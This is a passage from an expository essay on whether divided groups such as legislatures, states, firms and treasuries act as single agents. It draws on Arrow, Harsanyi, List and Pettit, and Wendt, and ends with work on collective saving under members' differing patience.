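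In the second edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason for wanting a consistent ranking. Without one, the result can depend on the order in which the options are compared. If the three factions first vote between roads and schools, and then between the winner and hospitals, they end up with hospitals. If they start with schools against hospitals, they end up with roads, and if they start with roads against hospitals, they end up with schools.

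Whether majority preferences go in circles affects whether a society is an as-if agent. Dennett's test is only about prediction, so a society could pass it even if Buchanan is right that societies have no values of their own. When the preferences go in circles, we need to know the order of the votes to predict the outcome, and knowing what the society "wants" doesn't help. A society with a settled majority could pass the test without being a person in any sense Buchanan rejects.

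In a 1992 article, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle applied the problem to law. When a statute is unclear, judges often ask what the legislature intended. Shepsle replied that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and called legislative intent an "internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". Different majorities could have passed different statutes, so he thought judges were mistaken to look for one intention behind the text that passed.

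Lupia and McCubbins, in *Lost in Translation*, reply that this reads too much into Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that every rule of the kind he studied fails for at least one combination of rankings, but no legislature may ever have that combination. The theorem doesn't show how often failures happen. They also object that results like McKelvey's assume that legislators know exactly what each policy will do and can change the law as often as they like without effort. In the budget example, each vote gains the winners 9 units. If drafting a new plan and gathering support for it took more than 9 units of effort from each of them, the first 100 would stay where it was.

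In *Congress Is an It*, Feinstein (2024) accepts that Shepsle's phrase once suited Congress but thinks it is now out of date. Using nine decades of congressional data, he argues that the people who write committee reports and draft bills now act for cohesive majority parties, which choose them for their loyalty to the party line. If he is right, a legislature can behave like one agent even though its members disagree deeply. But its goals are those of the majority party, so they may change if another party wins the next election.

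### What can stop a cycle

Some disagreements never produce cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of voters gives a consistent ranking if their preferences are *single-peaked*. This means the options can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. For example, people can disagree sharply about how much to spend on defence and still have single-peaked preferences.

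The three factions' preferences about uses are not single-peaked, because every use is some faction's last choice. With single-peaked preferences, the three options can be placed on a line so that nobody ranks the middle one last. If the Hospitals faction ranks schools above roads, schools become that middle option, and a majority prefers them to each alternative. Once the society is spending 100 on schools, no majority will support a smaller budget for anything else, so the society keeps its resources.

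A society with single-peaked preferences will not necessarily accumulate as much as possible. If it votes on how much to save, the median voter's favourite amount wins, and that amount may be small. The society then behaves like an agent with the median voter's goals. When people vote on several issues together, single-peaked preferences on each issue are not enough to make the society behave like an agent. Each voter in the triangle had one favourite point and liked policies less the further they were from it, but the votes still led far away.

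Some political theorists hope discussion can help, because people who talk a problem through may come to agree on what it is about, even if they still want different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to single-peaked. Ingham (2013), however, finds neither good theoretical reasons nor solid evidence for this effect.

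Legislatures can also limit what members vote on. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979), members vote on one issue at a time, so each vote can have a stable winner even if a vote on the whole package would not. If the three factions decide the size of the budget separately from its use, they will all vote for 100. Their votes on its use may still cycle, but nobody can propose giving up a unit of the budget to get a different use. This prevents the loss if the missing units are part of the proposals. If they are instead spent on cancelled contracts and half-finished buildings, the society needs a rule that limits how often it can change its decision.

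Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed this idea in their work on committees. If a committee can keep a proposal from reaching a vote, a policy may survive even though a majority would prefer something else. They called the result a *structure-induced equilibrium* because it comes from the rules as well as from what members want. A committee run by the Roads faction could keep 100 on roads by refusing to reopen the question.

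The political scientist William Riker objected that members also choose the rules. Two of the three factions would rather spend the money on hospitals, so they have a reason to take away the committee's power, and the constitution may not protect that power. In *Collective Mental Action*, Flanagan points out that the US Constitution lets each house of Congress write its own rules but doesn't settle who controls the agenda when members disagree. He thinks legislatures can still act collectively because their members have preferences about procedure, and a majority can support a shared way of making law. Such rules are likely to last longer than any one budget, because changing them takes effort and members don't know which side the new rules will favour in a few years.

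### How often real votes go in circles

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that cycles are too common for elections to reveal the will of the people. One of his examples is a 1956 bill to give American states federal money for building schools. Congressman Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to states with segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then voted down the bill. Riker thought that a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, another majority preferred the amended bill to the original, and a third preferred no bill to the amended one. If so, the bill failed because of the order of the votes.

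But the House never voted on the original bill against no bill, so Riker had to infer how members would have voted. In *Democracy Defended*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined this case and Riker's others, and argued that the historical evidence does not show the cycles Riker saw. Grofman also thinks that real politics is much more stable than the theorems suggest. Ingham says that Mackie "greatly overstates the case" against Riker, but also that cycles are less of a problem for democracies in which citizens decide policy themselves.

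In a 2014 review of 37 studies, Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 real elections, or 9.4%. Cycles seem to be more common in small bodies such as parliaments than in large electorates, where researchers have found very few. For comparison, if three voters each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) would produce a cycle. This share rises with the number of options.

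These counts are probably better evidence about elections than about budgets. Voters choosing between candidates often think in terms of left and right, which makes their preferences roughly single-peaked. When factions divide money and each wants it only for itself, some majority can always gain by taking from the rest, so every division loses to another one. If a legislature still passes much the same budget every year, its rules, party discipline and members' reluctance to reopen the argument probably keep the budget stable.

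### When a collective utility function exists

Arrow's rules use only rankings. They take no account of how strongly people feel, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what follows if we do use this information. His theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, such as a 50% chance of new roads and a 50% chance of new schools, and makes three assumptions:

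- Each member's preferences among lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility.
- The society's preferences do too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the society.

Harsanyi proved that the society's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

$$W=a_1u_1+a_2u_2+\dots+a_nu_n,$$

apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices. Roughly, this is because expected utility values a fifty-fifty lottery at the average of its two outcomes. The society's utility has to follow this pattern and can depend only on the members' utilities, and a weighted sum is what meets both requirements. If the society also prefers anything that benefits some members and harms none, all the weights can be positive.

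A society like this never has circular preferences. In the budget example, if each faction has a weight of one-third, spending 100 on roads is worth 110 collectively, 99 on hospitals is worth 109, 98 on schools is worth 108, and 97 on roads is worth 107. The factions' disagreements about how to spend the money cancel out exactly, but their shared wish for a larger budget remains, so the society always prefers more money and is indifferent to its use. This is the closest that conflicting goals come to producing an agent that accumulates resources for their general usefulness.

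The result changes if the factions' ends are opposed. As in the previous section, a faction with a share $s$ of a new unit gains $s-(1-s)h$. For $n$ factions that suffer the same harm $h$, the shares add up to one, so the total gain is

$$1-(n-1)h.$$

For the two factions that pay for border guards and guides, $h$ is 1 and the total is zero. A society that gives their goals equal weight has no reason to want more money, no matter how the factions divide it. With more factions or greater harm, it would prefer less.

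Harsanyi assumes that the society has consistent preferences. Arrow found that no acceptable rule could guarantee this, and Buchanan thought it was a mistake to expect it. Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how to compare different people's utilities and how much weight to give each person. It also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. If members disagree both about whether a new road will reduce traffic and about how much traffic matters, there is generally no collective utility function that meets all of Harsanyi's requirements.

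A government using the formula would also have to find out how much each faction cares, and the factions have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the Roads faction claims that its favourite use is worth 60 extra units to it instead of the true 20, while the others tell the truth. The weighted sum would then favour roads over hospitals even if choosing roads meant giving up 13 units of the budget.

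## When an organised group counts as an agent

Most governments manage to pass a budget even when parliament is divided, because a state has procedures for turning many people's views into one policy without adding up citizens' utilities. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, distinct from the individuals who belong to them.

On their account, an agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to bring them closer to those goals. A finance ministry does this when it forecasts a shortfall, compares the forecast with its target for the national debt, and raises a tax. It could not do this if it accepted both that revenue would fall and that revenue would rise. A group agent therefore needs a way to form consistent views when its members disagree.

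### A programme that nobody can carry out

Suppose that three equal parties vote on a state's budget. Low taxes bring in 100 units and higher taxes bring in 120. Full services use 100 units and reduced services use 80. Whatever is left over goes into the state's reserves. (The figures are invented.)

| Party | Low taxes? | Full services? | Build reserves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | yes | no | yes |
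| Red | no | yes | yes |
| Yellow | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each party's programme is affordable. Blue would cut services and save 20 units, Red would raise taxes and save 20, and Yellow would keep low taxes and full services and save nothing. But parliament approves low taxes, full services and saving 20 units by two votes to one each. It can't carry out all three, because low taxes with full services leave nothing to put into the reserves.

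Suppose three judges must find a defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken it, and the third accepts both. A majority then accepts each premise, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this problem the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already found a version of it in courts.

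Members here only answer yes or no, whereas in the voting cycles that Condorcet discovered they rank alternatives. The problem comes from the connections between the questions, and it can take months to appear. List and Pettit imagine a party that in January promises lower taxes, in June promises more defence spending, and in September has to decide whether to cut all other spending.

### Why a different voting rule does not help

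List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions and also whether both are true. It places three conditions on the rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

- *Universal domain:* the rule works whatever the members think, provided each member's own views are rational.
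- *Anonymity:* it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity:* the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee rational judgments, meaning that the group gives a verdict on every question, never accepts both a proposition and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts.

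In the budget example, anonymity and systematicity require that the rule's decision on each proposal depend only on how many parties support it. Each proposal has two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the state runs out of money. Rejecting them means higher taxes and reduced services, which leaves 40 units that can only go into the reserves the state has just rejected.

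Members can disagree and still produce consistent majority judgments. Suppose they can stand in a line so that, for every proposal, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority's judgments match those of the member in the middle, so they are consistent. Blue, Red and Yellow cannot line up like this, because whichever party stands in the middle opposes something that both its neighbours support.

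### Procedures that restore consistency

Each proposal in the budget has majority support, but the proposals can't all be carried out together. Any consistent programme therefore has to overrule a majority on at least one proposal, and which one depends on the procedure the group uses.

Parliament could settle the premises first. If it treats taxes and services as the premises and lets the answers determine reserves, it will choose low taxes, full services and no reserves. Two of the three parties wanted reserves, and each of them would have preferred its own programme to this one.

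The result can be even further from what members want. List and Pettit describe a company owned by its three workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts that the guard would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third cannot bear the loss, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three workers accept each condition, so a company that votes on the conditions separately will buy the guard.

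Buying safety equipment instead of raising pay is an investment, and a state could decide to invest in the same way. If a parliament voted separately on whether war is likely, whether a fuel stockpile would help and whether the country can afford one, it could decide to build a stockpile that no member supports.

Another procedure gives priority to earlier decisions. A parliament that has already voted for low taxes and full services must then vote against reserves. In general, whichever question comes last has to give way:

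| Last question | Result | Whose programme | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | No saving | Yellow | 0 |
| Services | Reduced services | Blue | 20 |
| Taxes | Higher taxes | Red | 20 |

The parties and their opinions are the same in every row, so whether this state accumulates anything depends on its parliamentary timetable.

Parliament could also send the conflict back for review and ask its members which policy they would give up. Yellow will want to drop the reserves, Blue the full services and Red the low taxes. Any policy they drop will have had the support of two parties. If no party has changed its mind, the review may not reach a decision, because majority preferences among the three programmes can form a cycle.

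A group can avoid this by giving somebody the authority to resolve conflicts. List and Pettit think company directors often have this role, though the shareholders can revolt. A finance minister who can veto spending has a similar role. The minister may pick a programme that only one party likes, but the state can at least carry it out.

Finally, the group could demand more than a simple majority. If there are $k$ proposals and each needs the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members, the accepted ones can never conflict. Fewer than $1/k$ of the members oppose each accepted proposal, so the opponents of all the accepted proposals together make up less than the whole group. At least one member must therefore accept everything the group accepts, and because that member's views are consistent, the accepted proposals are too. With three proposals, each needs more than two-thirds of the votes.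 None of the budget proposals gets that many, so this parliament would have no policy on taxes, services or reserves. List and Pettit expect that most groups with such a rule would be unable to get anything done.

### A treasury or an army with settled aims

These procedures can give an organisation aims that do not change every time its members vote. Suppose parliament told the treasury to hold reserves of 60 units against a financial crisis, and the instruction stands until a majority repeals it. Even if Blue, Red and Yellow never agree on anything else about the budget, the treasury can still forecast revenue, compare its reserves with the target and propose ways to close the gap.

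Such a treasury could show both signs of wanting resources as a means. If parliament blocks one tax, it can propose another or sell land, and it can stop once the reserves reach 60. An outsider could predict much of this from its instructions, without knowing which party is in office. An army with orders to be able to defeat any neighbour likewise has reason to want fuel, steel and recruits under every government. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to parts of a divided society, even if not to the whole.

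However, the treasury's aims may differ from the society's. Yellow never wanted the reserves, and perhaps nobody remembers why the target was 60. The officials may also have private reasons to want more revenue. And a state can contain several organisations that are each consistent but want the same money. If the treasury and the army both claim the 20 units that Red's higher taxes bring in, the state faces the same budget problem as before, this time between its departments instead of the parties.

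### States, firms, markets and humanity

A state has most of the procedures described above. Courts give priority to an earlier decision when they strike down laws that violate the constitution, and a cabinet must settle its ministers' conflicts before it can defend a single budget. Whether a particular state is an agent depends on how well these procedures work. A state whose ministries ignore the budget may lack consistent aims even if it has a seat at the United Nations.

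Consistency is easier for firms because the directors can impose it, and a shareholder who dislikes the result can sell the shares, which is much easier than changing countries. The remaining shareholders may want the dividends for incompatible purposes, but they can agree that the firm should make money. The firm has little need to decide what its profits are ultimately for, because it pays them out. A profitable firm may therefore be the best example of a group that pursues resources on behalf of people with conflicting ends.

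A market has no views to keep consistent. As Hayek described, prices coordinate people's plans without anybody having to rank the ends those plans serve.

A state can decide how to use its own treasury but only partly controls what the rest of the nation does. If it taxes households to add 20 units to its reserves and they save 20 units less in response, the state has accumulated resources but the nation as a whole has not. Evidence that a government behaves like an agent is therefore poor evidence about the wealth of its whole population.

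Humanity has even fewer ways to restore consistency among its goals. Most governments might favour cheap fuel, more farmland and larger forests, each for good reasons, but no body has the authority to reject the combination and make them choose. Some international organisations come closer to agency. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, calls the European Union a mixed case because it has institutions but lacks a state's central authority.

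### Does the group add anything to its members?

Wendt argues that states have intentions and act on them. Many other scholars of international relations talk about what states want but, if pressed, say that states are only "as if" actors and that the real ones are people. Wendt replies that if states were fictions, it would be a miracle that theories about their intentions explained world politics so well. He does not defend the rest of the analogy between a state and a person. He thinks that unless we give up the view that everything is ultimately physical, a state is at most a superorganism, like a beehive, and cannot be conscious.

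Wendt lists five objections to reducing a group's intentions to those of its members. The reduction may be circular, because describing people as citizens already presupposes a state. Members may carry out a policy that none of them personally intends, because of coercion, solidarity or a voting rule. An intention such as the American intention to invade Iraq doesn't depend much on which people hold it, and a state can outlive all its original members. No individual can fight a war or impose sanctions alone. And since people can only intend what they can control, no individual can have the group's intention.

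For accumulation, the most important point is that a group can keep to a plan while its members are replaced. A state may spend a century building a canal network, even though its engineers, tax collectors and ministers change and everyone who voted for the first canal dies before the last is finished. Knowledge can also be spread across a group's members. Wendt observes that states know how to fight a modern war, although no individual knows how to perform every task in one.

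Wendt's account of how states depend on people is less convincing. He says that two states whose members had identical intentions would have identical intentions themselves. But two parliaments with the same Blue, Red and Yellow parties can adopt different programmes if they vote on taxes, services and reserves in different orders. To predict the programme, we also need to know the rules and the state's earlier decisions. Wendt's claim may still hold if the members' intentions include the intention to follow those rules, but the individualist can count that intention too.

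*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a critical reply to Wendt, questions whether any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. This is a fair objection to a strong version of his view, but a weaker version needs only enough consistency to make the state's behaviour predictable. That consistency can vary between states and between policies of the same state.

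The philosopher Lars Moen attacks the argument from voting more directly in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023). He points out that members vote strategically to get the outcome they want, rather than simply reporting their judgments. Among the workers who all oppose the safety guard, the one who accepts that the danger is serious but doubts the guard can vote that the danger is *not* serious. Only one of the three workers then supports that premise, so the company doesn't buy the guard. Either of the others could block the purchase in the same way, so it goes through only if all three vote sincerely.

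Strategic voting can also make a group appear to have aims of its own. Suppose the three parties vote on taxes, then services, then reserves, and Blue cares more about reserves than about low taxes. If every party votes sincerely, the state will follow Yellow's programme and save nothing. Blue can prevent this by joining Red to vote for higher taxes. Red and Yellow then vote to keep services full, and the state saves 20 units. Only Red sincerely wanted higher taxes and only Blue valued saving above low taxes, but an observer might conclude that the state as a whole values saving above low taxes.

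*Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* applies the same criticism to legislatures and parties, arguing that we overlook strategic voting and agenda control when we treat these groups as agents. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2025), Moen describes group agency as a fiction that may be useful, but holds that the real agents are individuals.

Whether a useful description is literally true matters little for predicting whether a society accumulates resources, but the two sides give different advice about when to trust the description. Someone who knows only that the state saved 20 units last year will expect it to save again, while someone who knows why Blue voted for higher taxes will expect the saving to stop if Blue loses interest in reserves. Moen's criticism seems strongest for bodies that vote often on matters their members care about. It is weaker for a treasury whose officials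 follow standing instructions and would lose their jobs otherwise.

### Theories of agents made of agents

Social choice theory works up from individuals to the group. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, whose core members are Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak at Charles University in Prague, wants a theory that also works down from the group to its members, a subject they call *hierarchical agency*. Ordinary game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. They would like a "vertical game theory" for relations between a group agent and its parts.

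A group's influence on its members could reduce the conflict between them. A cult may change its followers until they want what the cult wants. A state can influence its citizens more mildly through schools, military service and national holidays. If a generation of Yellow voters learns at school that saving is a duty, the state no longer has to overrule them to build reserves. The parts of a group can also resist it or compete with it. For example, a team may be in conflict with its company when both want the loyalty of the same employees.

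Kulveit uses Dennett's test of prediction to decide whether a collection of agents forms a larger one, but doesn't think it fully answers the question. Richard Ngo, who has proposed a related theory, prefers the term *coalitional* to *hierarchical*, because a hierarchical theory might use different principles for citizens, ministries and states. He wants a *scale-free* theory, which would apply the same principles at every level, since political coalitions contain smaller coalitions, which contain smaller ones still. He also thinks that individual-level descriptions can miss something important. For example, everyone in a company could in principle have a separate agreement with everyone else, but in practice there is one personnel policy, and people fight over its contents.

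A 2026 proposal defines a *macroagent* as any optimisation process whose parts are themselves agents. It describes a macroagent by its parts, the information they share, and the mechanisms that govern how they interact, such as elections, courts and police procedures in a state. This definition is much broader than List and Pettit's and includes markets, which optimise for making things that people will pay for. But its author thinks most macroagents have some agency but are not full agents.

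According to the proposal, we can often predict what people in an organisation will do without knowing their deeper values, because money and prestige are useful to nearly all of them. The resulting behaviour may not reflect any sensible average of their values. A company may pursue profit with fewer scruples than most of its employees have, and a department may work mainly to enlarge its own budget. The author doubts that human civilisation counts even as a macroagent, since it does not clearly pursue anything as a whole. Wars are bad for nearly everyone, but it is hard to say whether they show that civilisation has bad goals or none.

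None of these proposals is yet a theory we could use to determine how much agency a particular parliament or empire has. They are mostly useful for posing the question, because they separate what the parts want, what the rules make them do and how the whole affects them.

### Measuring a group's agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a formal test. It compares a detailed model of the members and their interactions with a simpler model in which the group is one rational agent. The group counts as an agent if the two models make the same predictions, including about what would happen if somebody changed the members' preferences. An agent that is indifferent to everything could rationally do anything, so every system would pass if such agents were allowed. The paper therefore also requires the agent to be non-trivial, meaning that its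 behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

They tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

$$U=aq-bq^2-dQ^2,$$

where $q$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the total for all five countries, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ differ between citizens. The simple model gives each country a single utility function of the same form. The researchers then changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether the simple model could predict the new levels. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicted no change.

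One study compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report how much they value each outcome and pay for the effect of their report on others, so they have no reason to exaggerate. Under median voting, the middle proposal wins. Under random dictatorship, one citizen chosen by lot decides.

| Voting mechanism | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
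|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

How closely the same citizens resemble an agent can thus depend heavily on the rule they use to make decisions. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is close to what we would expect from Harsanyi's theorem, because the mechanism maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and adding functions of this form gives another function of the same form. Under random dictatorship, the country's behaviour depends on who wins the lottery, so a single set of national preferences predicts it badly.

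Jørgensen and colleagues chose a simple simulation over a realistic one, and it leaves out the hardest cases. Each country decides only one number, and its citizens' preferences about that number are single-peaked given what the other countries do, so neither a Condorcet cycle nor a discursive dilemma can arise. We would learn more about real governments from a test on a budget with several connected items.

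A measure proposed by MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also builds on Dennett's idea. It takes a possible goal, models the system as pursuing that goal imperfectly, and asks how much better this model predicts the system's choices than treating every option as equally likely. Suppose a treasury chooses each year whether to save or spend, and the candidate goal is larger reserves. If it saves with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one-half, its score in bits per year is

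$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A treasury that decides by tossing a coin scores 0, one that saves in nine years out of ten scores about 0.53, and one that always saves scores 1.

The score measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, but not what causes it. A treasury that saves every year because the law forces it to would also score 1 if we modelled it as free to choose. So would one that saves because each party has its own reason to vote for saving. The result also depends on which goals and options the analyst considers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

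Comparing two candidate goals can be informative even if no absolute score is possible. Suppose the treasury with a target of 60 units saves every year until it reaches the target, then spends its whole surplus. Until then, the goals "as much as possible" and "60 units" predict its behaviour equally well. Only its later behaviour can show which goal describes it better.

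## Saving and investing when members differ in patience

A treasury told to build reserves of 60 units must still decide how fast to build them. Saving faster leaves citizens less to spend now, and some mind waiting more than others, even if they all want the same things. Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of benefit received one period later. Someone with a factor of 0.9 would give up at most 0.9 units today for one unit next period, and a less patient person with a factor of 0.5 would give up at most half a unit.

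People in the same country differ a great deal in patience. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which differences within countries made up 86.5% of the variation in patience. A society can either choose one saving plan for everybody or let people save separately and trade with each other.

### Always planning to invest

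Suppose a group has a patient member with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient member with a discount factor of 0.5, and gives their utilities equal weight. In any period, the group can give up 10 units of benefit per member to provide 12.5 units per member in the next period. The patient member values the later 12.5 units at 11.25 and always wants to invest, while the impatient member values them at 6.25 and never wants to. The average value is 8.75, which is less than the 10 units given up, so the group does not invest today.

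To plan for later periods, the group has to value a unit of benefit $t$ periods from now, which it does by averaging its members' valuations:

$$D(t)=\frac{0.9^t+0.5^t}{2}.$$

Dividing $D(t+1)$ by $D(t)$ gives the group's discount factor between two adjacent periods, as it looks from today:

| Periods | Group's discount factor | Value of the later 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.70 | 8.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.76 | 9.46 |
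| 2 and 3 | 0.81 | 10.07 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.88 | 11.00 |
| Distant future | close to 0.90 | close to 11.25 |

The group therefore favours investing at any date at least two periods away. When that date arrives, the later 12.5 is again worth only 8.75, so the group takes the 10. If it decides afresh in every period, it will keep planning to invest but never do it.

Neither member's preferences have changed. The impatient member values a unit five periods away at only 3% of a unit today, while the patient member values it at 59%, so the impatient member's objection to a distant investment carries little weight against the patient member's view. The objection regains its full weight as the date approaches.

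Bostrom argues that impatience would not stop an agent from expanding. His argument depends on a constant discount factor, which ensures that a project worth starting in the future is also worth starting now. A group's discount factor can change over time even if each member's is constant.

### Why the group cannot simply pick one factor

The group could try to avoid these reversals by adopting a constant factor of 0.7, the average of its members' factors. But suppose someone proposes a plan that provides 47 more units of benefit now, 140 fewer next period and 100 more in the period after that. Its value at a factor of $\delta$ is

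$$47-140\delta+100\delta^2.$$

The patient and impatient members would each gain 2 from the plan, but at a discount factor of 0.7 it loses 2, so the group would reject a plan that both members want.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers members who each have a constant discount factor and all share one stream of consumption, such as a public budget. If the members differ at all in patience, every efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent. "Efficient" means that the group prefers one plan to another whenever all its members do. "Non-dictatorial" means that the group does not just follow one member, or several members with the same preferences. The theorem also assumes that the collective utility function is smooth and that there are more than two periods, since with only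 two the group could use the average discount factor without being inconsistent.

"Dictatorial" has a weaker meaning here than in Arrow's theorem. As Pakhnin points out, Jackson and Yariv's dictator is whichever member the group happens to agree with, who can change if preferences change. A society that always follows its median member would count as dictatorial in their sense. The theorem therefore allows a society to save consistently, like a single agent, provided it saves as one of its members would.

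Voting can produce such a society, depending on the procedure. If members vote once on a plan for all future periods, the median member's favourite plan can lose, because the most and least patient members can unite behind a plan with more consumption at the beginning and end and less in between. Pakhnin reports that if members instead vote in each period on what fraction of the current stock to consume, and correctly foresee later votes, the society follows the median member's plan.

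### Choosing for other people in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also asked how people would choose on behalf of others who differed in patience. Sixty people at a laboratory in Los Angeles each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. The experimenters assigned each member a discount factor and used it to calculate what each stream of benefits was worth to that member, so nobody had to wait for the money. After every round, the computer paired the choosers at random, and each received the payment that their partner had chosen for one randomly selected member. Participants earned $39 on average, plus $5 for turning up.

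One pair of choices involved a member with a factor of 0.2 and another with a factor of 0.9. The third member's payment was always 80:

| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period from now | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period from now | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 two periods from now | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

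Someone who wants the largest total will take the 105 if it is available now but wait for the 160 if both options are one period further away. More than a third of the choosers did this. Over several such pairs, 75% showed present bias, meaning they became less patient when the earlier benefit was immediate. Only one of the 60 choosers was consistent throughout. The published version, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), reports the same proportions and adds that roughly a third of the choosers acted as if they cared only about the total. The others also cared to some degree about how equal the payments were.

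### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that time-consistent collective choice is possible after all. They separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Time consistency:* the group still wants to carry out its earlier plan when the time comes.
- *Time invariance:* the group judges the future in the same way at every date, for example by always giving its members equal weight.
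- *Stationarity:* at any one date, postponing two options by the same amount of time does not change which of them the group prefers.

Any two of these imply the third. A person with a constant discount factor has all three, so we can't tell from that person's choices which matters most. A group that takes account of members with different discount factors cannot be stationary. The table for the patient and impatient members shows this, since the group's factor changes over time. The group must therefore give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv assumed invariance, so their group had to be inconsistent.

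The group can stay consistent if, in every period, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor and then rescales the weights to add up to one. The impatient member's weight starts at 50% and falls to 36% after one period and 5% after five. After five periods, the group's discount factor is $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.5=0.88$, as it expected at the start, and it makes the investment it had planned.

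Millner and Heal argue that it can be fair to reduce an impatient person's weight merely because time has passed. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent most of hers, while Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would look only at the future and divide what remains equally again, taking some of Bertha's savings to give to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share of the enjoyment, and reducing her weight over time takes account of this.

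The story is less convincing when different people decide at different dates. Millner and Heal also imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract, based on their own views about the future. They have no reason to give impatient citizens less weight just because there were impatient citizens before them. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, so the country may abandon its plans.

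Most public saving probably resembles the oil more than the inheritance. Bertha's property rights protect her savings from Ada, but an impatient citizen keeps the same number of votes from year to year. Millner and Heal have shown that a group can be consistent, but the group still needs an institution to hold it to weights that its impatient members have reason to reject.

They also reasonably object that the choosers in the experiment never revisited an earlier decision to see whether they still agreed with it. The choosers only compared benefits at nearer and more distant dates, which tests stationarity. Some might have planned to wait for the 160 and then done so.

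### When the same people save more or less

A group that foresees changes of mind can respond to them but may still save too little by its own standards. In *Collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2015) model a group whose shared fund earns a constant return. Members get the same additional benefit every time spending doubles. Each member $i$ discounts the future at a yearly rate $\rho_i$, where a higher rate means less patience.

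Suppose the group gives its members equal weight in every period and knows that it will do the same later. It then spends a constant fraction of the fund each year:

$$\frac{1}{\text{average of }1/\rho_i}.$$

With three members who discount at 1%, 2% and 4%, this is 1.71% of the fund. But the group would be better off, by its own judgement at every date, if it could commit itself to spending

$$\frac{\text{average of }1/\rho_i}{\text{average of }1/\rho_i^2},$$

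which is 1.33%. If it saves more today without such a commitment, it expects its future self to spend too much of the additional savings. If the members vote on spending in each period, they follow the median member and spend 2%.

Suppose the fund earns 1.5% a year. It grows if the group can commit itself, and shrinks if the group decides again each year, by either method. The members and their goals are the same in all three cases. The discount rates and the return are invented, but the formulas come from the model. In this example, whether the society accumulates resources or runs them down depends on whether it acts like a single consistent agent over time. Elections can add another kind of short-sightedness, even when citizens are equally patient.

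Real groups are sometimes more patient than their members. Pakhnin describes an experiment in which 60 people made decisions about money at different dates, first alone or in groups of five that voted by majority. They chose the patient option in 42.3% of individual decisions and 80.6% of group decisions, and the groups were also more consistent. Other experiments also found more patience in pairs and small groups. Pakhnin thinks that exchanging information in a group may change how people choose, which theories of fixed preferences leave out. This exchange is easier in a small laboratory group than in a large electorate.

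### When a market behaves like one planner

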